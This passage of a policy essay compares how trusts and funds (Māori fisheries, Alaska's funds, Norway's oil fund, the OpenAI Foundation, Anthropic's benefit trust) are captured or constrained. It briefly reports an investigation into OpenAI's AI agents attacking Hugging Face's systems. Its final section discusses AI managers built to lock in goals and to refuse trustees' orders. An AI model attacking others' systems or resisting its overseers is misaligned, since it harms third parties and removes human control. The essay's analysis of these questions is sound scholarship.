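The 2004 Act created a trust, Te Ohu Kai Moana, to allocate the assets and speak for Māori fishing interests. A separate company, Aotearoa Fisheries, ran the central businesses and owned half of Sealord. A chart in Te Ohu Kaimoana's *Brief to Minister TOKM 2020* (2020) shows that the tribes (iwi) were several steps removed from controlling the company. Fifty-eight iwi, in ten regional groups, chose ten members of an 11-member electoral college, and Māori organizations chose the other. The college appointed the trust's seven directors, who then appointed the fishing company's five to eight directors.

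Most iwi received shares that paid income from the company, but the trust held the shares that carried votes. It also kept 20% of the income shares on their behalf, and still held them when the bill to change the system was before Parliament, as Te Ohu Kaimoana told iwi. So 12 years of holding the assets had turned into a longer period in which iwi owned most of the income from the company but did not directly choose who ran it.

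The founders had planned for this problem. The Act required an independent review of the central bodies within its first 11 years. The reviewer reported in 2015, and iwi then voted for changes at general meetings. The Act required the trust to ask the minister for amendments to make any change that had enough support, and the trust did so in 2016 and 2017. Parliament passed the amendments in 2024, and they took effect on 26 July 2026, almost 34 years after the deed of settlement.

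Te Ohu Kaimoana called the changes the most significant to the settlement's institutions in 20 years. They abolish the electoral college, and iwi companies now appoint the fishing company's directors themselves. The trust can raise a levy from iwi only if they approve it, and must return any money it doesn't need. At the trust's general meetings, each iwi organization has one vote regardless of size, while the wider Māori organizations can vote only on the number, appointment and removal of directors.

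The trust forwarded proposals that reduced its own power, which counts against the view that holders always cling to power. But the law required it to forward the result, and also set the date of the review and gave iwi the vote. The longest delay came after the trust had made its request, when Parliament took until 2024 to act. A similar review clause would be fairly easy to add to the example trust's deed, and it would work better if the changes didn't also have to wait for a legislature.

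Iwi companies can still sell their shares in the fishing company only to one another or back to the company, and the trust has no expiry date. Parliament chose these restrictions to keep the settlement in Māori hands, but they also prevent an iwi that wants to leave fishing from offering its shares to the highest bidder. A central body can also fund legal disputes that a single small tribe would find much harder to pay for. In 2025, for example, the trust was in a dispute with the Crown over settlement quota, described in The Spinoff's *the crown has been siphoning off maori fisheries quota for decades*.

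### The Alaska Permanent Fund

In 1969 Alaska sold oil leases for about $900 million and spent the money within a few years. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment, by about two to one, that put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. Politicians could invest the principal but not spend it. The fund's income went into the state's ordinary budget unless a law provided otherwise, so later legislatures could choose how to use it.

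Governor Jay Hammond worried that they would eventually try to spend the principal too, so he wanted to give every resident a personal reason to defend it. A 1980 law would have paid larger dividends to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. The state then paid every eligible resident the same amount, starting with $1,000 that year. Legislators also abolished the personal income tax in 1980, so Alaskans received money from the state without paying income tax to it.

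The plan worked, perhaps better than Hammond intended. In 1999, with oil prices low, the state held an advisory vote on using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. About 83% voted no, even though the ballot question specified that the state would first pay dividends and protect the fund against inflation. Many voters apparently didn't trust politicians to stop there. The dividends produced increasing returns in Pierson's sense, since each year's payment gave people another reason to keep the system.

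Oil revenue fell again after 2014. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. One current and two former state senators sued, arguing that the dividend law required the full amount. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. It held that the 1976 amendment hadn't exempted dividends from the ordinary budget process, so the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it.

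A 2018 law allowed a yearly withdrawal of about 5% of the fund's average value to pay for both government and dividends, so larger dividends left less money for schools and roads. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising much larger dividends, but legislators repeatedly refused to fund them. The old dividend formula is still in state law, but legislators choose a lower figure each year. In 2025 they approved $1,000, when the formula would have produced nearly four times as much.

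People with low incomes have good reason to resist these cuts. A $1,000 cut takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income, whereas an income tax would usually take a larger share from the higher earner. This makes "capture by beneficiaries" a slightly unfair name for what happened. Residents own the fund through their state, and paying themselves is one legitimate use of it. But future Alaskans can't vote, and forty years of payments made some other uses much harder to propose.

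The fund's managers played a smaller part. They invest the money but don't set the dividend. The fund's trustees have argued for a constitutional limit on withdrawals, which would protect future residents as well as the fund the trustees run. Their campaign has had far less influence than voters' attachment to the dividend.

A dividend could protect the example trust from early raids in the same way, but only if the payments were large enough. Alaska's fund holds about $80 billion for roughly 640,000 recipients, or $125,000 each. If the example trust paid out 4% of its $1 trillion each year, everyone alive would receive about $5, and few people would defend the trust for that. Paying only Americans would give them a little under $120 each. A much larger national fund, as in some US proposals for an AI wealth fund, could create a constituency like Alaska's. But the assembly in year 30 would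 then have to take away people's yearly payments before it could use the money for anything else.

### The Alaska Native corporations

Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples in December 1971, partly because oil companies needed clear title to build a pipeline. Native people gave up their remaining claims in return for about 44 million acres of land and $962.5 million. Congress gave these assets to 12 regional corporations and about 200 village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation formed later for Natives living outside the state. Each Native person alive when the law was enacted received 100 shares in their regional corporation, and many also received shares in a village corporation.

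Congress and many Native leaders preferred companies to reservations like those in other states, where federal officials held land in trust and controlled much of its use. The corporate form gave Native shareholders a vote and a board of their own. It also brought in rules designed for businesses. Directors had to think about solvency and profit, creditors could claim corporate assets, and land that families used for hunting and fishing became company property.

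Nobody could sell the shares for 20 years, but after December 1991 anyone would be able to buy them. People born after the law passed had shares only if they inherited them or received them as a gift. Thomas Berger, a former Canadian judge, visited about 60 villages in the early 1980s to find out how the settlement was working. In *Village Journey* (1985), he reported that people feared losing their land through sales, bankruptcy, corporate takeovers and taxes. He recommended that the village corporations transfer land to tribal governments, which would belong to every member of the community and couldn't be bought.

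Berger's criticism applies even if the directors are honest and want to preserve the land. Suppose their company has borrowed $20 million for a fish-processing plant that fails. If the land is its only other valuable asset, they may have to sell some of it. The choice in 1971 to have a company own the land constrained later decisions, because it made keeping the land for the people who lived from it less secure than it would have been under another form of ownership. Several of the corporations lost large sums in the 1980s.

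Congress amended the law before the deadline. The amendments, which became law in early 1988, continued the ban on selling shares unless holders of a majority of a corporation's voting shares voted to lift it. They also protected undeveloped land from many creditors and taxes, and let shareholders vote to issue shares to younger people. The regional corporations have kept the ban on selling shares.

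This is the best example in these cases of beneficiaries changing a founding rule before it could harm them. The founders had made shares open to sale by default after 20 years, and Native organizations persuaded Congress to reverse that default in year 17. They succeeded because they had a specific threat and a fixed date to organize around. But the reversal did not include Berger's main proposal, and most of the land stayed with the corporations. By then the corporations had staff, contracts and shareholders who received dividends, so changing the rules on shares was much easier than giving the land to a new owner.

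Existing shareholders also gained control over who could join them. If a corporation pays 1,000 shareholders $1,000 each a year, admitting 1,000 younger people on equal terms cuts each payment to $500. Shareholders in some corporations, including Arctic Slope and Sealaska, have voted to issue shares to younger people anyway, since many of those people are their own children and grandchildren. Shareholders in other corporations haven't. In a trust for everyone alive, the existing beneficiaries wouldn't be related to most of the newcomers.

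### Norway's oil fund

Norway created its fund by law in 1990 and first put money into it in 1996. The finance ministry owns the fund on behalf of the state and sets its investment mandate, and a part of the central bank manages it. The fund is now worth roughly $2 trillion, twice the example trust's starting assets.

In 2001 parliament endorsed a spending rule proposed by the government, under which the state should, over time, spend no more than the fund's expected real return. The government estimated that return at 4% a year, then lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The rule allows larger withdrawals in a recession, and the state spent more during the pandemic. Parliament decides the amount each year when it passes the budget.

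The central bank, which manages the fund, has no vote on spending. It also has no obvious reason to oppose spending, because the ministry covers its costs, around 0.04% of the fund, instead of letting it keep a percentage as profit. The bank does ask for wider powers, much as North would expect. It has publicly recommended more than once letting the fund invest in unlisted companies, and the government has refused. In 2017 it also publicly advised selling the fund's oil and gas shares, since the state already depended on oil. The government agreed to sell only some of them.

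Norway's fund has still influenced Norwegian politics. At the end of 2001 it held about 600 billion kroner, and 4% of that was 24 billion. At 20 trillion kroner, 3% is 600 billion. Ministries and voters have adapted to this income, which now pays for about a quarter of the state budget. A parliament that wanted to stop using it would have to raise taxes or cut spending sharply.

The portfolio may also have begun to affect the country's ethical rules. For about two decades the fund had excluded companies on ethical grounds, such as involvement in certain weapons or serious human rights abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions pending a review, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies. The fund's holdings had made the old principles harder to act on, though supporters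 of the pause could argue that a broad index fund was never meant to judge so many firms. The example trust's assembly would find it similarly hard to act on its principles if it wanted less AI.

### Sorting the outcomes

Several of these results have more than one plausible cause, so the last column gives the main reason to doubt the classification.

| Outcome | Best description | Main reason for doubt |
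|---|---|---|
| Māori assets went to iwi, and urban organizations got no direct share | Constraint | The commission also argued for this reading in court |
| About half the Māori assets stayed in central bodies | Possibly capture by managers | Iwi supported the model, and central assets could help Māori without tribal ties |
| Alaskans blocked other uses of their fund's earnings in 1999 | Capture by beneficiaries | The beneficiaries were also the owners |
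| Alaska's politicians cut the dividend from 2016 | Neither | Residents without dividends to defend might have accepted a tax instead |
| Native land became company property | Constraint | Many Native leaders had wanted companies |
| Some corporations have kept younger people out | Capture by beneficiaries | Others voted to admit them |
| Norway has mostly kept to its spending rule | Neither | The budget now depends on the fund |
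| Norway suspended ethical exclusions | Constraint | Parliament can restore them |

Capture by managers has the weakest support in these cases, with only one possible example. Capture by beneficiaries and constraint are easier to find. This goes against the simplest version of the argument that holders will steer the decision, in which the people who run a fund are the main danger. Beneficiaries, who have votes, can have just as strong an interest in keeping the existing arrangement.

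The managers in these cases also had less opportunity to keep control of the decision than the example trust's board would have. A minister appointed New Zealand's commissioners, and Norway's finance ministry can change the central bank's mandate. None of the managers both chose their own successors indefinitely and earned a percentage of the fund. The cases are therefore better evidence of whether those limits work than of what trustees would do without them.

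Holders mostly gave up wealth or control when outsiders could force them to. New Zealand's commission had to satisfy a minister, the courts and impatient tribes, and its successor faced a compulsory review. Alaska's fund pays out what legislators approve. These cases offer little evidence against Michels or Acemoglu and Robinson, because the holders rarely had a free choice. Supporters of design can point out that the outside pressure often came from rules written years earlier.

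As with endowments, the funds that failed are easy to overlook. Nauru, a small Pacific island, put income from phosphate mining into a trust for the time when the phosphate ran out. The trust held more than a billion Australian dollars around 1990 but had lost most of it by the mid-2000s through bad investments, borrowing and government overspending. So little money remained that Nauruans never had to settle a dispute over its final use.

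## What the first bodies built around AI wealth show

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, is the closest real counterpart to the example trust. At the end of 2025 it held equity and share rights in that company worth about $167 billion, and it owned very little else. Its directors choose their own successors. But nobody has set a date for an assembly, or anyone else, to decide what the money is for. The directors choose uses as they go, and whatever they don't spend stays invested in one AI company.

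### The charity and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. When it applied for tax exemption the next year, it told the tax authorities it had no plans to form joint ventures with for-profit companies or help develop commercial products, according to TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*. It also said it intended to make its research freely available. These plans didn't stop later directors from doing otherwise. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw no problem with that, since the later structure may not have occurred to anybody in 2016.

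OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave only about $130 million, far too little to train large AI models. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Microsoft first invested $1 billion, and its return was capped at 100 times that amount, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Profits above the caps were to go to the nonprofit.

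The cap worked a little like the Windfall Clause. It cost investors almost nothing unless the company made an enormous fortune, which seemed unlikely in 2019. By late 2024 it seemed much more likely, and investors supplied $6.6 billion on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more ordinary company with no cap on profits. These new investors had never agreed to keep the old terms, so they broke no promise. But once OpenAI had accepted their money, keeping the cap would have been expensive.

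Pierson's concept of increasing returns fits this sequence fairly well. Larger models needed more money, which gave investors more say over the terms, and each funding round made it harder to go back to being a research charity, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

### The board that dismissed Altman

By 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of its subsidiary. On 17 November that year, four of the board's six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he hadn't been consistently candid with them. They gave the public few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. OpenAI announced Altman's return less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

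The directors had about as much formal power as a founding document could give them. But the employees and Microsoft had the informal power that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, and it was enough to reverse the decision. Many employees also had money at stake, because they expected to sell shares soon at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

The episode isn't a clear case of capture, because employees may have thought that the directors had made a bad decision and explained it badly. An outside law firm later concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to control an asset that consists largely of people. If most of OpenAI's staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept its legal rights over a company worth much less, whereas a trust that owned farmland would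 still have the land if the farm's managers resigned.

### What the 2025 recapitalization changed

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also reviewed it. OpenAI revised the plan under pressure from both. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings dropped her objections after OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, with the sole right to appoint the new company's directors.

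OpenAI Group became a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission. On other matters, they may also weigh stockholders' financial interests.

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps and received ordinary equity. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time, with roughly 27% held by Microsoft and 47% by employees and other investors.

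Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how large the company becomes. Suppose a single investor had put in $1 billion with returns capped at $100 billion, and only the nonprofit had a claim on the rest. If the company eventually paid out $120 billion, the nonprofit would receive $20 billion under the cap and about $31 billion with a 26% stake. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $900 billion under the cap but only $260 billion with the stake. The two arrangements would pay it the same amount at a total payout of about $135 billion. The real company had many investors with different caps, so its break-even point was probably much higher. The nonprofit's old claim would still have been worth more at extremely large payouts, which are the cases that the plan to accumulate first and decide later mostly concerns.

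The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A 26% stake worth $130 billion values the company at $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. The further the share price rises beyond tenfold, the more shares the Foundation gets.

OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake in the company as an advantage, because the Foundation's resources will grow with the company. The stake is also a strong constraint. Suppose the Foundation's directors came to believe that the world needed much less AI, and acting on this belief would halve the company's value. The Foundation would lose about $70 billion in equity and probably nearly all of its $26.8 billion warrant, or 58% of its $167 billion stake. The example trust could at least have bought other assets before its assembly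 met. The Foundation can reduce the problem by selling shares, but the warrant pays only if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has no shareholders or voting members, so its board fills its own vacancies. The board also appoints and can remove the company's directors. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation keeps these powers over the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of stock, Class N. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares with the right to vote for directors.

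The Foundation's directors can give up the Class N stock. They must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the change.

In practice the two boards are mostly the same people, with nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sitting on the company's board. Two of the nine joined in July 2026: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reads their appointment as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027.

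The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee, and Paul Christiano, whose argument for gathering flexible influence started this discussion. The Foundation announced in September 2026 that Christiano would join its board and the committee, and would attend the company's board meetings without a vote. The committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds, and its chair can't be a director of the company.

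Christiano's appointment also shows how much small differences in wording can matter. Delaware required the Foundation to have, within a year, two directors who were not on the company's board. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" in addition to Kolter. One could read this as requiring an existing director to leave the company's board, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Instead, the Foundation added Christiano as a new director, and no existing director lost a seat on either board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, accepts that this only just met the requirement, about six weeks before the deadline.

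OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together, which is an understandable aim after 2023. But many of the Foundation's powers are powers to refuse the company's proposals. If the company's board wanted to sell a large part of the business, the nine people on both boards could vote for the sale as company directors, then vote on whether to approve it as Foundation directors. Kolter and Christiano could both object and still lose 9 to 2. To block the sale, they would need four of the nine to change their minds.

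Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman could be a counterexample, but not an encouraging one.

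*OpenAI Report Card* also objects to directors' outside investments. It cites a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras. According to court disclosures, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes in Cerebras. A stake gives a director a motive to favour a deal, but doesn't show that he influenced it or that the terms were bad for OpenAI. Overlapping boards make these questions harder to settle, because the directors best placed to examine a deal for the Foundation may already have approved it for the company.

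### Who can hold the Foundation to its mission

A mission to benefit all of humanity rules out very little. Mint's article, by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, notes that OpenAI's tax form for 2023 described AI that "safely benefits humanity", unconstrained by a need for financial return, and that the form for 2024 dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. This change didn't amend the nonprofit's founding certificate, which the attorneys general required it to keep. But directors have used much the same mission to justify both giving research away and selling it, which Mahoney and Thelen would call conversion.

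In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone alive. An official elected by a state of about a million people therefore represents more than eight billion. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets there and has a written agreement with OpenAI that a San Francisco court can enforce. Only the two parties have rights under the agreement. It addresses one common weakness of public supervision by letting the attorney general hire experts to review major changes at the Foundation's expense.

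As a large shareholder, the Foundation could sue the company's directors for neglecting the mission, but nine of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

Elon Musk, who helped fund OpenAI in its early years, sued Altman and others for allegedly betraying the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit, and the case went to trial in 2026. A donor may be able to sue a charity for breaking promises made to him, but a member of the public who was only supposed to benefit normally can't. No verdict in the case would give humanity in general a right to sue. Musk also owns a competing AI company, which gave him another reason to want OpenAI restrained. The example trust couldn't rely on a donor like him to sue in year 30, when its founders might all be dead.

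The attorneys general therefore matter more than any private plaintiff. They have preserved the nonprofit's control once, and *OpenAI Report Card* reports that California's attorney general is investigating an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Their successors may be less interested, and an agreement that depends on one official's attention could gradually weaken even if its text stays the same.

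### Grants of 0.025%

The Foundation's tax filing for 2025, which the press covered in December 2026, gives the first official valuation of its new wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year, or 0.025% of its holdings at year-end.

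That percentage is accurate but rather unfair, because the Foundation received its stake on 28 October, about nine weeks before the end of the year. It had started 2025 with only about $14 million on hand, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), so $41 million was a large sum by comparison.

The OpenAI Foundation's plans are larger. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI, but set no timetable. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. The table compares these amounts with the $167 billion. It also includes the 5% payout rule for private foundations, which doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation.

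| Amount | Dollars | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Pledge for the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| One year at a private foundation's 5% | $8.35 billion | 5% |
| Commitment of October 2025, with no end date | $25 billion | 15% |

At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion. If its holdings meanwhile grew by 5% a year, it would finish with about $518 billion. So it could keep every promise it has made so far and still have three times as much to allocate as it had at the start.

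The Foundation keeps its shares by default, and the same self-appointing board decides each year how much to release. Someone who favours accumulating first might welcome this, since most of the money would remain uncommitted, but nobody has said that the Foundation is waiting for people to reflect.

Early evidence from 2026 suggests that grants are rising. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a short item on a Chinese business site that relays other reports, says the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. If these figures are right, the Foundation is roughly on course to meet the pledge.

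The slow start had practical reasons. The nonprofit's spending had fallen from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after most of the work moved to the new subsidiary, and it made only $7.6 million in grants in 2024. North would expect an organization to be bad at something it had hardly done. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the restructuring as opening the way to significant resources that the Foundation was only starting to use.

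The Foundation has since had to hire people who know how to give money away, and some came from the company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, as head of AI resilience and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, as head of work with civil society. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the health programme, came from an outside grantmaker. People who know AI well are useful in these jobs, but former executives may find it harder to consider spending money on things the company would dislike.

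### The advisory commission

In 2025, OpenAI convened a temporary commission of outsiders, including the American labour leader Dolores Huerta, to advise on how its nonprofit should organize its giving. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes the commission's guidance as nonbinding. Meanwhile, OpenAI negotiated separately with investors and regulators over how much control the nonprofit would keep.

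The commission recommended that OpenAI give the nonprofit much more money and consult communities widely about how AI was affecting them. OpenAI acted on at least some of this. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the $50 million fund opened to applications in September 2025 and that December gave $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organizations. These grants were nearly everything the Foundation gave away that year. It later awarded the remaining $9.5 million and added $50 million for 2026.

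Letting 208 groups choose how to use the money they received was a rare transfer of discretion, but a small one. The two rounds together come to $100 million, or 0.4% of the $25 billion commitment. The nonprofit gained much more with the restructuring, and OpenAI would probably have restructured in some form without the commission, because its investors had made their funding conditional on a restructuring.

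Selznick's distinction between sharing power and sharing the appearance of it applies here, though imperfectly, because some money did reach community groups. Investors had leverage over the structure, while community leaders gave public advice on the part that remained. An assembly with the commission's powers could similarly influence small parts of a trust's budget. But it couldn't force a vote on its own proposal, and the agenda-setter model suggests that this power would matter more than a hearing.

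### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, described a different arrangement in 2023. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect some of the company's directors. The number was to rise in stages until the trust could elect a majority. The shares pay no dividends and the trust can't sell them, so they give it no money to spend.

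The trust would lose no money if its directors slowed the company down, and the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so the trust avoids the conflict that the OpenAI Foundation faces over its own assets. But the arrangement leaves the final uses of the company's profits almost entirely to its shareholders, so the trust isn't a holding body in the accumulation plan's sense. The arrangement shows how founders might have one body hold the money and another oversee the business that earns it.

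Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. They serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their successors in consultation with the company. Short terms make it easy to replace a bad trustee, but only if the other trustees want to. Christiano, one of the original five, left in 2024 for a government post. He has now served on the oversight bodies of two competing companies. That experience is valuable, but the overlap also suggests that few people are qualified for these roles, which could be a problem for founders who want ten independent boards to check each other.

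Most changes to the trust's terms need the agreement of the trustees and either the company's board or its other stockholders. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but the 2023 announcement doesn't give the percentages.

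This bypass protects the company against trustees who act foolishly, but it also lets the people the trust is supposed to restrain remove the restraint. Jefferson would have wanted the public to be able to use it too. The rising threshold is sensible because it makes mistakes easier to fix early, before the trustees have much power, and the arrangement harder to overturn later.

A stock market listing wouldn't automatically remove the trust's powers, because listed companies can have several classes of shares with different rights. But it could change how easily stockholders can use the bypass, and the definition of the required majority can matter as much as its size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 75% and that founders, staff and large investors own 80% of the voting shares before a listing. If these insiders agree, they can already override the trustees. After the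 listing they own 60%, the public owns 40%, and only half of the public's shares are voted. If the rule requires 75% of all shares, the insiders need another 15 points, or three-quarters of the public shares that are voted. If it requires 75% of the shares that are voted, the insiders have exactly enough, with 60 out of 80.

The trustees could also agree to weaker terms before a listing, perhaps because investors had asked for them and the company needed capital. OpenAI's experience in 2024 suggests that pressure from investors is probably strongest when a company is raising money.

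### Public funds for AI shares

Some American politicians and companies would rather put AI wealth in a public fund than rely on a company's founders to create a suitable body. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed transferring half of the shares in large AI companies to the public. In 2026, OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The Trump administration ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in 2025, and later that year it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel.

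If a fund holds half the shares in a country's AI companies, it matters a great deal who votes them. If a government minister does, whoever wins the next election gains great influence over those companies. If the fund abstains, owners of just over a quarter of all shares can outvote everyone else. In the Intel deal, the government agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. That keeps politicians out of ordinary business decisions, but it also strengthens the existing managers. An independent board could vote the shares instead, but whoever appoints that board could then influence its votes.

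Transferring shares to a fund determines who owns the wealth, but whoever writes the fund's rules decides how it is used. Paying citizens also determines much of how the wealth is used, before anyone has thought about it for long. The payments could create a constituency like the one that defends Alaska's dividend, but only if the fund were very large. Half of OpenAI at its October 2025 valuation would be worth $250 billion, and paying out 4% of that a year would give each American about $29. Paying everyone $1,000 a year at that rate would require a fund of about $8.5 trillion.

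The default is just as important. If the law requires an annual payment, people receive money even when politicians do nothing, but if the legislature must approve spending in its budget, as in Norway, the money stays invested until a majority acts. The second default keeps more uses open, though any government short of money would be tempted to draw on the fund.

Public ownership would also discourage regulation, because a state that owned half of the AI industry would lose money whenever it tightened the rules on AI. Voters might accept the loss, but those who relied on the dividend would have a reason not to. This effect would be weaker with OpenAI's broader portfolio than with a fund that held only AI companies, provided that the prices of other businesses didn't also depend on AI.

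### Reading a short record

The OpenAI Foundation has held its stake for little more than a year, so the same facts can fit very different explanations. Suppose you think there is an even chance that its directors are steering it towards indefinite growth. Such a foundation might have a 90% chance of giving away less than 1% of its wealth in its first year, but a sincere new foundation that is still hiring staff might have a 70% chance of doing the same. Grants that low should then raise your estimate only from 50% to about 56%. After ten years of low grants, the two explanations would be much easier to tell apart, because a sincere foundation would no longer have reasons to be slow.

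Constraints on the Foundation are easier to see early because they depend on what it owns and the terms it has accepted. Its dependence on one company's share price and the loss of the profit caps are already visible, although a future board could in principle negotiate a different claim.

The evidence of capture is mixed. Investors got the ordinary shares they wanted, and employees reversed the board's most important decision. Both groups used leverage that the nonprofit's founding documents hadn't allowed for. But the nonprofit kept legal control after two attorneys general intervened. The overlapping boards create an opportunity and a motive for capture from inside, but they don't show that any particular grant or refusal was self-interested.

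A decision that required the directors or the company to give something up would be much better evidence. The directors might sell a large block of shares before the warrant expires in 2040, block a profitable release that the company wanted, or let an outside body choose their successors. An unwise board could do any of these for bad reasons, but a board devoted to the company's growth would be unlikely to do them.

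## Whether AI managers would loosen or tighten the hold

People ran all the endowments, commissions and funds in the earlier cases, and some of the results depended on having people in charge. Zedra earned fees from the National Fund, and OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Other results would probably have been much the same with AI in charge. English judges kept the National Fund close to its old purpose because the law required it. Alaskans voted to protect their dividends, and Norway's budget would depend on oil money whoever invested it.

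The precedents set by human trustees carry over only in part. The law generally requires a trustee to be a person or a company, so the example trust would probably keep a human board. But suppose that by year 10 AI does all the trust's investing, accounting and legal drafting, and the trustees only give it instructions.

### Managers with no careers to protect

AI managers might loosen the hold because they would have less to lose. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman point out that most people who work for an institution also want other things, such as survival and status. If designers understood well enough how AI systems acquire goals, they could build a manager that pursued only the goal they gave it. If its institution were due to close after 30 years, such a manager wouldn't argue for an extension to keep its job.

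AI could also shrink the reward for capture. Much of the trustees' $1 billion in yearly fees would pay people to manage money. If AI did that work for $20 million, the founders could cap the fees at $50 million, and the trustees would have a twentieth as much income to defend. But the company that supplied the AI would want to protect its contract, and AI companies would still want the trust to keep their shares.

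Changing the trust's purpose should also be easier, because 30 years of investing experience would matter much less. Once one AI system had learned to run a hospital, the trust could copy it to 500 hospitals in an afternoon. AI could also prepare a costed plan for each of 200 possible uses of the money, so the assembly wouldn't have to compare a working operation with a rough proposal. But AI couldn't put up the hospital buildings that quickly, bring back an old forest, or find buyers for trillions of dollars of AI shares at the current price.

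The assembly's members would also get better advice, at least if their AI was honest. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes criticising the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. A member with such an adviser could check the trustees' figures overnight, without relying on experts whose careers the trust's grants had funded. The notes also argue that refusing to hand decisions over to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true of investment decisions, but letting AI choose the final uses would change the plan, because the point of waiting was to let people decide.

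The most useful AI manager might be one that protected the process of deciding how to use the wealth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution could be designed to resist all change except through a few chosen routes, such as voting or moral reflection. People who are very unsure what they want might set up conditions that only the results of their own deliberation could change. The example trust's founders want something close to this. An AI manager built this way would refuse if the trustees ordered it in year 29 to postpone the assembly.

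### Preserving the founders' instructions

An AI that can't be talked out of its instructions will keep following them whether they are good or bad. Most of *AGI and Lock-in* is about how an institution could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, to keep almost any goal for millions of years.

The institution would start by storing its goal in an AI's mind instead of a document. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a new technology, because they wrote down too little of what they believed. An AI system could spend years discussing difficult cases with the founders, then answer questions on their behalf after they died.

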